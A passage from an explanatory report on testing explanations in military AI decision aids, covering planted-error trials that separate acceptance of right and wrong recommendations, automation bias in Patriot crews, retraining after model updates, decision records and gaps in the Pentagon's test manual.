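Good situation awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one, so testers have to measure decisions directly. They can do this by planting errors in the machine's recommendations and having operators review them in a simulator without knowing which ones are wrong. Each operator reviews one set of recommendations with the explanation on the screen and a different, equally difficult set without it. Half the operators start with the explanation so that practice does not favour either condition.

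The errors should resemble known failures, such as an outdated entry, a civilian vehicle with a military label, or a track that has inherited another aircraft's identity. Testers should have the real software generate the explanations for its wrong recommendations, because explanations they write themselves may accidentally be less convincing.

Suppose operators review 100 recommendations in each condition, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

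| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 78 + 5 = 83 |
| Accepted recommendations that were wrong | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 of 93 (16%) |

With the explanations, operators accepted nearly twice as many wrong recommendations, although accuracy was almost unchanged, at 83% instead of 84%. The explanations made operators more willing to agree with the machine but didn't help them tell its good advice from its bad. A supplier could report the accuracy figures truthfully and leave this out.

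Accuracy hides this because it counts both kinds of error equally. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does *w* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The total harm is then

without explanations: 8*w* + 8

with explanations: 15*w* + 2.

The explanations reduce the total only if *w* is less than 6/7, or about 0.86. In a planned attack on a building, *w* should be far higher, because an analyst can usually look again later at a wrongly rejected target, but wrongly accepting one may kill the people inside. If *w* is 10, the explanations raise the total from 88 to 152. On a ship facing incoming missiles, rejecting a correct warning could kill the crew, so *w* might be below 0.86. The armed force, not the supplier, should choose the weight before anyone sees the results.

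Overall accuracy is even more misleading when the machine is usually right. If operators behaved the same way with 1,000 recommendations, of which only 20 were wrong, the explanations would raise their accuracy from 89% to 96%, but they would accept 15 wrong recommendations instead of eight. Testers should therefore always report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations separately.

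Twenty planted errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. If operators accept 15 of the 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Testers need more errors and more operators. But they should also include some long sessions with very few errors, because operators who expect one recommendation in five to be wrong will be unusually suspicious.

A condition in which operators work without the machine is worth adding. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 75% of the time can be worse than none. A good explanation might improve such an aid and still leave operators worse off than they would be without it.

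### Does it hold up under load and deception?

Testers then repeat the trial at the pace and length of a real shift, with radio traffic and other tasks. If operators reject 14 of 20 wrong recommendations when they have five minutes for each, but only 6 of 20 when they have one minute, the explanation may be useful at the slower pace. The commander can use the result to limit how many recommendations each operator reviews per hour.

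Some operators have too little to do. A general who asked researchers to study the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Testers of an air-defence display should therefore plant some errors after hours of inactivity.

To test for deception, a separate team can give the system decoys, false reports and tampered data while testers count how often operators notice. An explanation may fail this test even if it is faithful. If the system mistakes a convincing decoy for a rocket launcher, its heat map could correctly highlight the launch tubes, which would make the operator more confident in the wrong label. Operators would probably do better with a second source that the decoy did not affect.

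### Training crews to overrule the machine

A good display does little for operators who can't recognise when to overrule the machine. Hawley, the US Army psychologist, concluded in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He writes that officials considered the requirement for human control met even when it meant little more than a "warm body" at the console. An army inquiry had criticised the Patriot crews' training for its emphasis on "rote drills".

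Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work. In 2006, American Patriot officers could qualify in about eight months and enlisted operators in about nine, though more than half of the enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, and American air traffic controllers 28 to 40. The comparison shows how little time the US Army allowed for a job in which mistakes can kill people, though it does not prove that longer training prevents shootdowns.

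Practice should include the machine's known failures. Hawley and colleagues draw on research recommending that operators learn how reliable a system is, why it fails and in which situations. An instructor could show trainees past recommendations from a town where the system often goes wrong, have them decide on each one, and then explain why their decisions were right or wrong.

Crews that repeatedly practise the same failures can learn to spot those failures without becoming more alert to others. The Defense Science Board recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises", but Hawley and colleagues warn that each surprise can become routine once it enters the training programme. Instructors therefore need a steady supply of new cases, and should keep some for examinations only.

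After the shootdowns, the army taught crews that Patriot could be wrong and showed them how to question its labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that the training was still not much longer than before. He also reported that similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. A crew that passes a scripted test may therefore be badly prepared for war.

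*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. The planted-error trial could serve as the qualifying test. The Israeli Patriot force provides a precedent, as its operators automatically lost their place on alert duty if they failed a periodic hands-on test.

Hawley himself doubts that training is enough. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying vigilant and aware of the situation. Puscas notes that selecting operators who sustain their attention better than others can help but does not remove the problem.

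### Retraining after a model update

An update can make a model more accurate and still leave its operators less prepared for its errors. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 test cases right and the new one gets 93, because the update fixed seven errors and introduced four. Operators will be looking for seven errors that no longer happen and will not expect the four new ones.

*Machine Failing* (2024) describes a similar problem with conventional software. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment.

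Air traffic control is a sensible model for retraining. According to Hawley and colleagues, a qualified American controller who moved to another centre had to start on-the-job training again, although an experienced person might finish sooner. An armed force could treat a major software update in the same way. Engineers would run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Operators would practise on the cases where the recommendation or explanation had changed, then repeat the planted-error test before using the new version in operations.

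This is difficult with a system that keeps learning in the field, because it does not change on a single date. The simplest solution is to keep the model fixed between scheduled updates. If the armed force does not accept that, it has to retest the system and its operators often enough to catch important changes.

### Records of a decision

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the machine did and what the operator saw. ARI points out that engineers could trace the logic of older systems such as Aegis and Patriot after an accident, because their rules gave the same output for the same input. Investigators can rerun a learned model too, but only if somebody has kept the right version and inputs. A useful record includes:

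- the inputs as they stood at the time, with copies of the database entries, because someone may correct the originals later
- the versions of the model and other software, their settings, and any random numbers they used
- the recommendation and explanation exactly as they appeared on the screen
- what the operator opened, for how long, what he or she decided, and any reason given at the time
- the system's mode, the orders in force, and the number of recommendations waiting

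Investigators should not rely on regenerating the explanation. LIME may highlight something different on a second run, and a language model may write a different justification. The new explanation could be better than the one the operator saw, which would make the operator's mistake look less excusable than it was.

A fictional inquiry published by CIMSEC, an American maritime-security organisation, shows why the software version matters. An AI system mistakes a temporary civilian clinic for a command post because of the vehicles, antennas and radio traffic around it. Investigators find that a restart eight days earlier had returned the software to an older version, which its developers had trained for another region. With only a list of these cues, the investigators might have blamed the model and missed the faulty restart.

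Testers can check the records before a war. They give the records of a simulated decision to people who were not there and ask them to reproduce the recommendation and what the screen showed. If these people cannot reproduce both, the records are incomplete.

### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the American rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine how well a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and they continue after it enters service. The manual covers much of what the four tests cover, but in general terms.

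| Test | What the manual requires testers to evaluate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Interpretability, meaning how far people can interpret the model's decisions | How to establish that an explanation gives the real cause |
| Understanding | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance | The method and the pass mark |
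| Decisions | Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations |
| Load and deception | Performance in realistic conditions and under attack, including poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model | Whether the explanation misleads operators during such an attack |

Some of the manual's requirements are stricter. Testers must have an independent set of data that the developers have never seen, with examples unlike those used in training. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data, and test plans must track changes to data and models. The manual also requires an evaluation of the instructions that users receive. For systems already in use, testers must support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Returning to an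 earlier version is a sensible safeguard, provided that operators know when it has happened.

The manual's largest gap is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore covers an image classifier but not a route planner that learned by trial and error, or the language models in Maven. The Pentagon says it will extend the manual when suitable test procedures mature. The Department of Defense's more recent *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests of autonomous systems, which take place while engineers are still working on the design.

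The manual does not itself require the Pentagon to publish test results. It tells testers to report their results under the general rules in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The Pentagon's testing director publishes an unclassified annual report on major programmes, but many detailed results are classified or restricted. No public report appears to show how often operators of Maven or any autonomous weapon accept right and wrong recommendations, with or without explanations. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could use a list of the errors that operators miss. Legislators with security clearances could still examine the full results, and the Pentagon could at least disclose whether it has run such a test.
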